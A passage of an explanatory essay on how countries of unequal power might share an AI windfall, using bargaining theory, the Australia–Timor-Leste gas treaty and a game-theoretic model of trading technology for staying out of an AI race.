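# Sharing AI windfalls between countries of unequal power

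## What it means to share an AI windfall between countries

International AI benefit sharing means giving other countries access to the gains from artificial intelligence, as money, as use of AI systems, or as the means to build them. Governments, United Nations bodies and AI companies have all called for it, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Many of these calls are based on the expectation that more advanced AI will bring an AI windfall, meaning gains that are very large relative to the world economy and that go first to a few firms and countries. If it does, the United States and perhaps China will have gains that almost every other government wants, and will have to decide how much to share, with whom, and in return for what. In strategic benefit sharing, the giver expects something back, such as restraint, political support, scarce inputs or stability.

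### How large a windfall is, and where it would land

The term comes from a proposal about companies. In a 2020 report, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely high profits. The report suggested a threshold of annual pre-tax profits equal to 1% of gross world product, the total output of all countries. In *The Windfall Clause*, a talk on the same proposal, O'Keefe put the figure at trillions of dollars a year and said a developer could not expect to earn that much without a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

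A country's AI windfall would include its firms' profits and the tax on them, as well as new medicines, cheaper services and military advantage. How much of this a government could offer other countries depends on how much control it has over the AI companies. An American government that exercised little control over them might have little to bargain with beyond higher tax revenue.

No windfall on this scale has arrived. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion a year in August 2026, and the whole market for generative AI at nearly $200 billion, or around one-thousandth of the world economy. Much of that revenue goes to costs. The two companies burn through more than $30 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's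 spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The subject still matters because revenue is growing quickly. The two firms' revenue rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If it only tripled each year from here, it would reach roughly 1% of world output in a little over two years, though profits on that scale would come later, if at all. You and Bye run the same kind of extrapolation further and call it very naive.

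American companies earn most of the current AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of what a group of 34 AI start-ups earns, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Computing power, or "compute", is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. China is not about to close the hardware gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce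 less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

AI models are less concentrated in one country than compute is. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index, even though private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year and only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. (These investment figures exclude Chinese state spending.) In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), though the gap changes with each new release. A government can therefore look to either country for a capable model, but it has to rely mostly on the United States for large amounts of compute. The industry also depends on Taiwan, a much smaller economy, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost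 every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### What a country can share, and why it would

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the options by the stage of the AI business at which sharing takes place. At the earliest stage, countries can share the resources for developing AI (compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods). In 2024, for instance, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local developers, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. Development resources are much more useful together than separately, so a country with donated chips and nobody trained to use them gains little. Chips are also the resource that the leading AI states have the strongest reasons to keep.

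A country can instead share access to finished systems through ordinary applications, through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), or by publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, has helped low- and middle-income countries buy American AI technology, but it authorised just under $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. That sum is small compared with the barriers to access. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025 a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection at the time.

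Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. A firm that signs a Windfall Clause commits to sharing money before it has any windfall, when the promise is easy to make, but keeping it can become very expensive by the time it falls due. OpenAI started out with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to a non-profit organisation. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement to make itself more attractive to investors.

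Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing. One is development, meaning faster growth and better services in poorer countries. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes in Africa for this reason in 2023. Another is technological self-determination, a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs and without undue outside control. India's government has made applications built on freely available models a core part of its IndiaAI initiative, and Stanford HAI finds more governments pursuing "sovereign AI" strategies.

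The remaining motive is geopolitical. A leading state may want others to adopt its safety standards, stay out of a race to build the most advanced systems, help enforce its export controls, or buy from its companies rather than a rival's. In 2024, the American government pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues observe that recipients of such help may then be more inclined to side with the giver on how to govern the technology. Countries do not have to be friendly to share benefits. The United States, for example, gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit.

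These motives can conflict. Requiring the recipient to use only the giver's cloud services makes a gift more useful to the giver, but a government seeking self-determination would want to avoid such a condition. Suddenly withdrawing a benefit does even more damage, because a country that has planned around it may end up more exposed than if it had never received it.

Much of this sharing may also prove unnecessary. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and the price of using leading models through an API has fallen steadily, though it is still high for people in poor countries. At early 2025 rates, moderate use of one advanced model cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Benefits that do reach a country through ordinary trade are part of its outside option, meaning what it gets if it signs no deal, so other countries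 cannot offer them in exchange for a concession.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) reserves the term "power sharing" for gifts that strengthen the receiver enough to change the balance of power between it and the giver. Other gifts leave that balance as it was. The distinction matters because the kind of gift affects what a country will agree to in return. A government might accept aid or software in return for modest commitments, but it would probably want more before giving up its own advanced AI programme. Otherwise, the leading country could abandon the agreement with full control of a powerful technology and leave its partner with little in return.

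Justen calls the line between benefit sharing and power sharing fuzzy, and cash, the standard form of benefit sharing, shows why. A grant of $100 million does not change the balance of power between the United States and Kenya. But money buys chips, engineers and weapons, and Justen accepts that a very lucrative transfer the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power sharing. This is a practical concern at the scale of a windfall. A tenth of a $1 trillion annual profit would be $100 billion a year, about eight times what private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025.

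Giving a country access to AI through a company's own servers shares the benefits more clearly than it shares power. The company can monitor what users ask, filter the answers, slow the service down, offer a model one to three generations old, or cut the connection. Developers already use this control. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their main services from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Revocable access may even shift power towards the giver. If a country runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model, the supplier or its government gains a new way to put pressure on that country.

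Model weights are different because the giver cannot take them back or watch how the recipient uses them. Justen counts sharing a frontier model's weights as power sharing, but how much power they give depends on their age and the recipient's hardware. In October 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At least in that field, a year-old model would therefore offer the recipient little beyond what it could download for free. A country with few AI chips can run only a few copies of a large model.

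A vote on whether and how the leader deploys a new system transfers neither money nor technology, but it can still be a clear form of power sharing. If the vote amounts to a veto, the leader can no longer act alone on decisions that may affect its security, whereas the leader concedes very little by granting one voice among dozens on an advisory council. Justen likewise counts seats with significant decision-making power as power sharing, and an invitation to an ethics working group as an ordinary benefit.

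In a trade, the leader can most safely give what it can later withdraw, but a weaker country has good reason to discount such gifts, especially when it must give up something permanent in return. Weights and vetoes are worth more to the weaker country because they are harder to take back, but the leader will hesitate to offer them for the same reason.

### What countries owe and what they would sign

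Much of the support for sharing is moral and does not depend on the giver benefiting. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even people who contributed nothing to its invention. They base this claim on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the common stock of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the global economy. They open with the example of the obstetric forceps, whose inventors, a London family, kept them secret for more than a century while women and infants died in childbirth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider no single argument decisive. The appeal to human rights, for instance, loses its force once people have the essentials of a decent life. They also acknowledge that they offer no detailed plan for achieving universal benefit.

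Governments have a poor record of acting on duties of this kind. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. A state that won't give that much is unlikely to hand over a share of its most valuable technology for moral reasons alone, though it might do so in exchange for something it wants. Even readers persuaded by the moral case therefore still need to ask which arrangements a powerful country and a weaker one would both accept, and which they would keep once one of them could gain by breaking the deal.

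## When a deal leaves both countries better off, and how power sets the split

A country will sign a voluntary deal if it expects to do better than its outside option, which is what it would get without the deal. The surplus is whatever the deal adds to the sum of the two countries' outside options. A deal can satisfy both sides only if there is a surplus. Many divisions of the proceeds would then be acceptable to both, so the governments have to bargain over which to adopt.

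In a simple example, country A has a large AI industry, and country B is small but has something A can use, such as cheap electricity for data centres or a scarce mineral. Without a deal, A gets $100 billion a year and B gets $4 billion. With one, they get $120 billion in total, a surplus of $16 billion. Both gain from any division that gives A more than $100 billion and B more than $4 billion, so B could end up with anything between $4 billion and $20 billion.

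### An even split of the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one division out of that range. He set four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The two sides leave nothing on the table. If their positions are identical, they get the same. Changing the units in which one side measures its benefit makes no difference. Nor does removing an option that the two sides would not have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the division that makes the following product as large as possible:

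(A's payoff − A's outside option) × (B's payoff − B's outside option)

If A gets 108 and B gets 12, the product of their gains is 8 × 8 = 64. If A gets 110 and B gets 10, it is 10 × 6 = 60, and every other division also gives less than 64. As long as each side simply wants more money and can pass money freely to the other, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus. Only the surplus is split evenly, so B gets a tenth of the total because its outside option is so small.

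Nash's conditions describe a sensible settlement but not the bargaining that leads to it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modeled that bargaining as two sides taking turns making offers, where delay makes the surplus worth less to both. If they are equally patient and offers follow quickly, they split the surplus almost evenly. If one side is less patient, it gets less. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the value of the surplus by 5% for A and by 10% for B, and A makes the first offer. A then takes about 69% of the surplus, and B ends up with about 9 instead of 12. A government that is short of revenue is likely to be less patient, so an even split is probably an optimistic assumption for poor countries. It is still a useful baseline because it isolates the effect of the outside options.

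### How A's power changes what B gets

The table changes A's and B's circumstances and splits the surplus evenly each time.

| Situation | A without a deal | B without a deal | Total with a deal | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 120 | 16 | 108 | 12 |
| A can replace B | 115 | 4 | 120 | 1 | 115.5 | 4.5 |
| A can replace B and also weaken it | 115 | 1 | 120 | 4 | 117 | 3 |
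| A's own gains reach 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 1,020 | 16 | 1,008 | 12 |

In the second row, A has found another supplier or a substitute for B's mineral, and can reach 115 without B. B contributes the same mineral as before, but a deal now adds only 1 to what the two countries could get separately, so B's gain drops from 8 to 0.5. Advanced AI might itself cause this kind of change, for example by helping the leading country design around a scarce material. B can also improve its terms by finding an alternative. If a rival of A offered B a deal worth 10, B could get 15 from A.

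In the third row, A can also make B worse off if B refuses, perhaps by imposing a tariff or cutting off a cloud service that B's banks rely on. B's outside option falls to 1, so it signs for 3. That is better than refusing, but less than the 4 B had before A made the threat. Judging whether a weaker country gains from a deal therefore requires comparing the deal with the country's position before bargaining began, as well as with what it would have if it refused.

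A threat of this kind works only if B believes it, and carrying it out usually costs A something too. In this example, A gains nothing from the threat if carrying it out would cost 3 or more. B's outside option could also fall without anyone intending it, for example if AI systems in A took over the customer-service work that B's firms used to sell abroad. B would then negotiate from a weaker position.

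In the last row, the windfall raises A's own gains tenfold to 1,000. B still adds 16 and still gets 12, so B's share of the total falls from 10% to about 1%. B gets none of the windfall because A would have had the 1,000 anyway. If B's mineral went into every AI chip, so that B's contribution grew with the windfall from 16 to 160, B would get 84. A weaker country's prospects in a trade thus depend much less on the size of the windfall than on how much of it the leader would lose without that country. Taiwan, whose chip factories supply almost the whole industry, is in a far stronger position on this measure than a country that can offer only its goodwill.

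### When A cares how much B gains

So far, A has cared only about its own payoff. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with the other side. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that they do, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much it minds a gap between them. The value of k is high between old adversaries and lower between allies.

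A state that follows Grieco's formula would still accept a deal that gave each side 8, because neither gains more than the other. A more suspicious government might insist on gaining more than its partner. Suppose A will sign only if it gains at least 1.5 times as much as B. The surplus is still 16, so B can gain at most 6.4, leaving 9.6 for A. B ends up with 10.4 instead of 12, but a deal is still possible because the two sides can divide the surplus however they like.

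Some benefits are harder to divide. Suppose A would hand over the weights of an AI model in return for a military base, each side would gain 8, and neither could pay the other any money. A would gain only as much as B, which falls short of the margin it requires, so it refuses and both countries forgo a gain of 8. A payment of 1.6 from B to A would make the deal acceptable, but B may not have the money, and A's voters may object to selling the weights at any price. A could also offer something smaller, such as an older model or access through its own servers. A veto over the leader's decisions is harder to scale down, because a partial veto is worth little. Relative-gains concerns are therefore most likely to block deals over power sharing, where the benefit often cannot be divided and the giver has most reason to worry about how the receiver will use it.

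The split A will accept also depends on whether its leader cares about the absolute gap with B or the ratio. An even split of the surplus leaves the absolute gap at 96 but narrows the ratio from 25:1 to 9:1. To remain 25 times as rich as B, A could let B gain only about 0.6. Few governments would probably be that strict with a small country. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains when a partner could use its gains to attack or coerce them, and that cooperation becomes easier when war is too costly to consider seriously. B could threaten A by passing model weights to A's main rival, but not by gaining an extra $8 billion.

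Duncan Snidal, also in 1991, showed that concern for relative gains limits cooperation most when only two states matter. With more states involved, each partner's gain is a smaller threat, and a state that refuses every deal falls behind those that cooperate with one another. On this argument, concern for relative gains should be much greater between the United States and China than between either of them and Kenya, though their rivalry may still affect what each is willing to give a third country.

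### Whether a huge windfall makes giving cheap

A more hopeful argument is that a leader with a large enough windfall has little reason to fight over shares. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) considers two rivals when the total resources available to them grow a thousandfold. He assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same whether a country starts rich or poor.

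Suppose the two countries start with equal shares. If the total grows by only 50%, a country that takes 90% of the new total gains more than twice as much utility as it would from taking half. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% gains it less than 9% more utility than taking half, and even the other country, with a tenth of the total, has 200 times what it started with. Trying to seize the larger share could provoke a conflict in which both lose most of the new wealth, so Drexler concludes that a reasonably fair division would be safer for each. He calls futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

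The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on when leaders decide. Drexler points out that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about whether a life-changing windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, even though the logarithm treats both as one doubling. His case therefore requires leaders to choose in a single step, before the expansion. A government that already has 500 may value the other 400 quite differently, which is one reason promises to share can fail over time. Drexler also accepts that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He thinks countries could be secure from one another despite very unequal resources, but leaves the case for this to be made elsewhere. This is a large gap, because a leader who fears rivals may refuse to share even when the money means little.

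A windfall can make A more willing to give without giving B any more leverage in the negotiations. If A has 1,000 and utility is logarithmic, giving away 10 reduces A's utility by only about a tenth as much as it would have when A had 100. But logarithmic utility also makes each extra dollar worth a great deal to B, so B has more to lose if the talks fail. Applying Nash's rule to logarithmic utilities gives B about 10.3, slightly less than the 12 it gets when both sides care only about the amount of money.

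Official aid gives some idea of how much rich countries will share voluntarily. Donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to preliminary data from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies. That implies a combined income of about $67 trillion. If AI brought donors an annual windfall of that size, 1% of it would be about $670 billion, nearly four times current aid. But 1% of a $1 trillion annual windfall would be only $10 billion, or about 6% of current aid. The windfall would have to reach about $17 trillion a year for a 1% share to match current aid.

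If the windfall were very large, rich countries could therefore transform aid budgets at little cost to themselves, but it is less certain that they would. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, even though the OECD's figures imply that donors' combined income rose in dollar terms. American aid fell by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total decline, according to IISD's *ODA in Historic Decline*. Aid had earlier grown by about a third, between 2019 and 2023, but recipients had little say in either change. A country that receives money because the donor can easily afford it has no way to penalise the donor for stopping.

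### Petroleum in the Timor Sea

A dispute over natural gas between Australia and Timor-Leste (East Timor) is a good test of this logic, because the two countries are very unequal and the weaker one's share rose sharply. Australia has about 500 times as much land as Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002 after a long Indonesian occupation. Greater Sunrise, a pair of gas fields, lies between them, about 150 kilometres from Timor-Leste and 450 kilometres from Darwin, Australia.

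On the day Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, it signed a treaty with Australia that gave it 90% of the petroleum revenue from a jointly managed zone. But the two governments counted only 20.1% of the Greater Sunrise field as inside that zone and assigned the rest to Australia, so Timor-Leste's share of the field was about 18%. A second treaty in 2006 raised that share to 50%. It also extended the 2002 arrangements for another 50 years and placed a moratorium on settling a permanent sea boundary, according to the Conciliation Commission (2018), which later took up the dispute.

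Timor-Leste had thus gained a larger share while setting aside its main claim. Australia was comfortable without a further deal, since it would keep half of Greater Sunrise and would not have to negotiate the boundary. It was also allowing companies to develop smaller fields just west of the joint zone. According to AsiaGlobal Online's *The Timor Sea Dispute*, Australia thought delay better served its interests in the oil and gas.

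Timor-Leste could not easily wait for a deal. Its petroleum fund, into which the country paid all its oil and gas revenue, supplied 82% of the government's budget in 2016. Most of that revenue came from one field, Bayu-Undan, which the commission expected to stop producing in 2022. In a bargaining model, this should have made Timor-Leste the impatient side and left it with poor terms. Timor-Leste still improved its terms, chiefly by making it harder for Australia to refuse to negotiate.

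#### Espionage claims and the 2006 treaty

Timor-Leste first alleged that Australia had spied on its cabinet's discussions of the treaty in 2004, and in 2013 it began an arbitration case challenging the treaty's validity. Later that year it took Australia to the International Court of Justice over documents that Australian officials had seized from one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers in Canberra. Australia eventually agreed to return them.

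Timor-Leste withdrew the arbitration before the tribunal had ruled, so Deakin University's *Australia-East Timor CMATS treaty dead in the water* goes too far in treating the later scrapping of the 2006 treaty as effectively confirming the spying claim. Australia did prosecute a former spy and his lawyer in connection with the allegation, and later dropped the charge against the lawyer, according to The Diplomat's *Australia-Timor Leste relations*. The risk of an adverse ruling mattered for the bargaining because, if the tribunal had struck down the treaty, Australia would have lost the moratorium that protected it from boundary talks.

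#### Conciliation and Australia's reputation

In April 2016 Timor-Leste became the first country to use the compulsory conciliation procedure in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention lets a state opt out of binding rulings on its sea boundaries, as Australia had done, but a neighbour can still require it to take part in conciliation, in which a panel of five hears both sides and proposes a settlement. Australia argued that the panel had no authority over the dispute, but the panel rejected this in September 2016. Australia then had to negotiate in good faith, though Lowy Institute's *Timor Sea dispute* points out that it had no duty to reach an agreement.

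A non-binding process might have achieved little by itself, but Australia was then urging China to obey an international ruling on the South China Sea, which made its own refusal to negotiate a boundary with a much smaller neighbour awkward. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, called the dispute "a major diplomatic liability" and reported that members of the US Congress also used a defence bill to encourage a settlement. These pressures worsened Australia's prospects without a deal, though they did not give Timor-Leste a better alternative to one.

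In the worked example, this is like reducing A's outside option from 100 to 92, because A would now lose 8 through reputational damage and legal risk if it refused. B's outside option is still 4, so the surplus grows to 24 and B gets 16 instead of 12.

Timor-Leste may even have weakened its legal fallback during the conciliation. As a confidence-building measure, it ended the 2006 treaty in 2017, and the two governments agreed that the 2002 treaty would apply again in its original form. On paper, this returned Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise to about 18% until the two sides could agree on something better. Timor-Leste also gave up some of its leverage by withdrawing its arbitration cases. In return, Australia committed to negotiating a permanent boundary. The Conciliation Commission thought these steps were essential to building trust, but they were risky for Timor-Leste. The commission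 acknowledged that the country had turned to conciliation partly because it lacked other options.

Timor-Leste's gamble worked. Under the treaty it signed with Australia in March 2018, it gets 70% of the revenue from producing the gas if a pipeline takes the gas to a plant in Timor-Leste, or 80% if the gas goes to Darwin. It also receives all future revenue from the other fields in the former joint zone. Australia got a settled boundary, an end to the court cases and better relations with its neighbour.

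#### How much the case proves

Pressure on Australia was only one reason for this result. The Lowy Institute's *Timor Sea breakthrough* notes that Australia also had an interest in a neighbour that could support itself without aid. Timor-Leste compromised too, partly because its legal claim to the whole of Greater Sunrise was doubtful. The law limited both sides, and the Centre for International Law's *Small States, Legal Argument, and International Disputes* uses the case to challenge the idea that Australia held all the power. A weak country without a similar legal claim, or without a treaty that obliges the stronger country to take part in talks, could not count on the same outcome. No AI treaty gives countries a comparable right to require a leading AI power to hold talks over its revenue.

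Australia may also have given up less than it appears from the percentages. Greater Sunrise was undeveloped in 2018, and a share of a field that may never produce is worth less than a share of one already producing. By contrast, production at Bayu-Undan had brought Timor-Leste about $23.5 billion in revenue and Australia about $2.4 billion by early 2017. Timor-Leste complained that this 90:10 division was misleading because, by its calculation, Australia had received 55% of the total economic benefit once the gas plant in Darwin and the activity around it were included. Australia disputed the method, and the Conciliation Commission found neither side's analysis fully convincing.

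This disagreement explains the two percentages in the 2018 treaty. The plant could go to only one country, but revenue can be divided, so the governments could offer Timor-Leste ten extra percentage points to make up for having the plant in Darwin. Timor-Leste wanted the plant as the start of an industry on its southern coast, and extra revenue was a poor substitute for that. The companies with rights to the field insisted that only the Darwin option was commercially viable. Australia said it had no preference as long as the project made commercial sense, so by this stage the main obstacle was a disagreement between Timor-Leste and the companies. A bargain between governments can fail in this way whenever private firms hold the asset, as they do in AI.

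Greater Sunrise was discovered in 1974 but has still not produced any gas, so neither country has earned any production revenue from it. In October 2026 the Australian company Woodside agreed to sell its one-third stake to Timor-Leste's national oil company for up to $200 million, of which $175 million is due only after the first cargo of liquefied gas, according to OEDigital's *Woodside Agrees to Sell Greater Sunrise Stake to TIMOR GAP* (2026). With another purchase already agreed, Timor-Leste is set to own the whole project and can now choose to bring the gas ashore in Timor-Leste.

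But it has no experienced operator. Clark and Tan, in *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner*, report that the government is looking for one and hopes to produce the first gas in 2034. Clark, in *Le Timor oriental prend le contrôle du projet gazier Greater Sunrise*, cites a study leaked in 2022 that put the cost of developing the field with a plant in Timor-Leste at $14.1 billion. If the country had to pay for that alone, the project would use up about three-quarters of its petroleum fund, which stood at $18.9 billion in June 2026.

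## A model of trading technology for staying out of an AI race

Nash's rule shows how two countries might divide a surplus, but it assumes that both will keep the deal. A deal over AI would have to last for years, with no court to enforce it, while one country's lead grew or shrank. So it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

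In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal between a country leading the race to develop AI (the leader) and one that is behind (the laggard). The laggard stays out of the race, and in exchange the leader shares some of its discoveries. They built the model to find out when such a deal could hold. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the paper's illustration is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. No later version seems to have appeared.

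### How the race and the pact work

Each country has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. The game runs in periods, each with four steps:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A country that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both countries equally.
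3. If a discovery brings a country to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation, the race ends. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge this takes, so each discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the decisive one.
4. Otherwise, the country that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give the other.

A unit of knowledge that only the leader has gives it a fixed benefit in every later period. Once the laggard has the same unit, the two compete for that benefit and each gets half. The leader therefore loses half the benefit of any knowledge it shares, even if the laggard never threatens it. The first country to reach transformative AI wins a prize in every period from then on, and the other suffers a loss in each of those periods.

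"Accidents" covers any harm that spills over borders, such as a trading system that crashes markets or a tool that terrorists learn to misuse. In the model, accidents come from trying out something new, so a laggard that adopts what the leader has already tested causes none. The expected harm therefore halves when only the leader does research.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, which keeps the gap between them the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both countries return to racing permanently. The leader shares the smaller advances but not the final discovery, transformative AI itself, so the laggard gets no part of the windfall.

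Real discoveries don't come in units, so the two governments would need some other measure. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. The date would matter because year-old models may add little to what the laggard can download for free. The leader would probably have to share newer systems, or the knowledge of how to build them.

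### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In the model, a race is easiest to avoid when one country is far ahead, if everyday AI advances are not worth much. A distant laggard then gives up without getting anything in return, or the leader shares technology with it to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect".

If everyday advances are worth more, even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps doing research, because catching up on older discoveries is worth the effort. The leader has little to fear from such a laggard and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A laggard that is very close behind may think its chances of winning are good enough to turn down the deal. A deal is then possible only at some gap in between, if at all. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

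A numerical example illustrates the model. A benefit next period counts for 95% as much as the same benefit now. A country that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. Each country expects to lose 0.25 per period from the accidents of each country that does research. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4. With these numbers, both countries keep the deal when the gap between leader and laggard is 2. The laggard breaks it at a gap of 1, and the leader breaks it at 3 or more.

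The table shows why. The outcomes come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its payoffs. These figures are total values in today's terms, with the laggard's measured against a world in which neither country does more research.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's value from the deal | Laggard's value from a race | Leader's gain from withholding a discovery | Leader's loss from the race that follows | Outcome |
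|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 | Leader withholds |
| Very large | Near 0% | −2.4 | −12.7 | 8.6 | 6.4 | Leader withholds |

The leader's gain from withholding a discovery is the same at every gap. Withholding saves it half of 0.9, or 0.45, in every later period. A benefit of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today, so the gain is 0.45 × 19, or about 8.6. But withholding also starts a race, and the leader loses more from the race the closer the laggard is. At a gap of 2 this loss is slightly larger than the gain, and at a gap of 3 it is slightly smaller.

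The laggard's figures at a gap of 2 are both negative. It would prefer that nobody did any more research, since it will probably end up on the losing side with or without a deal. It signs because racing would be even worse. A weaker country may thus keep such a pact and still be worse off than before the race began.

With the same numbers, a hopeless laggard keeps racing because its research costs 1.25 per period, including its own share of the accidents it causes, and brings in about 3.4 by letting it catch up on older discoveries. If a unit of knowledge were worth less than about 0.33 per period instead of 0.9, a distant laggard would give up. At values between about 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would keep racing if it got nothing, but the leader would gain from sharing whenever the gap was large enough.

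#### Why lower stakes can remove the deal

In the model, countries can find it harder to cooperate when less depends on winning. Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1 per period and leave everything else unchanged. The laggard now accepts the deal at any gap, because coming second is no longer so bad. But even at a gap of 1, the leader would lose only about 7.4 from a race, which is less than the 8.6 it gains by withholding a discovery, so it refuses to share at any gap.

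This result probably makes high stakes look better than they are, because the model holds the chance of an accident fixed, while governments desperate to win could cut corners on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow for this in a companion model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where each country can deploy a more powerful but less well understood version of a technology. They find that a laggard deploys the riskier version when it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, but too far behind to win safely. A pact might therefore be most feasible when the gap is moderate, which is also when losing the pact would be most dangerous.

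### Why cash payments can unravel

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race instead of giving it technology. A single payment at the start would not work, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem but let the gap between them grow, since the leader keeps making discoveries and the laggard does not.

Suppose the laggard would give up unpaid once it was 5 units behind. The deal then falls apart in steps:

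1. At a gap of 5, the leader can stop paying without starting a race, so it stops.
2. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments. If discoveries come quickly, it has little money left to look forward to, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance.
3. The leader expects this, and sees no reason to pay a laggard that is about to race. It therefore stops paying at a gap of 4.
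4. The laggard now expects the payments to end at 4, so it has the same reason to start racing at 3. The argument repeats at each smaller gap, until the two sides would not agree to the deal in the first place.

Technology sharing avoids this because the laggard receives one unit for every discovery the leader makes. A laggard that is 2 units behind today will still be 2 units behind in ten periods, and its threat to return to the race will be just as strong, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing for as long as the race lasts.

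A cash deal does not always unravel. If discoveries are rare, the laggard at a gap of 4 can expect many more payments before the next discovery, and may prefer to keep collecting them. Stafford and Trager find cases in which cash works and technology sharing does not. Technology sharing holds and cash fails when everyday discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Few would dispute that everyday advances are coming quickly in 2026, so whether AI now fits that description depends on how soon one expects transformative AI.

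Access to AI through the leader's servers has the same weakness as cash, because the laggard can use the technology without learning how to build it. Money and revocable access are the safest for a leader to give, but they let the gap widen until the leader no longer needs to give anything. Sharing know-how is closer to sharing power, and it works in the model because it leaves the laggard able to do harm if the leader stops sharing.

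### Whether the pact survives cheating

So far, each country can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also test the pact when one of them cannot.

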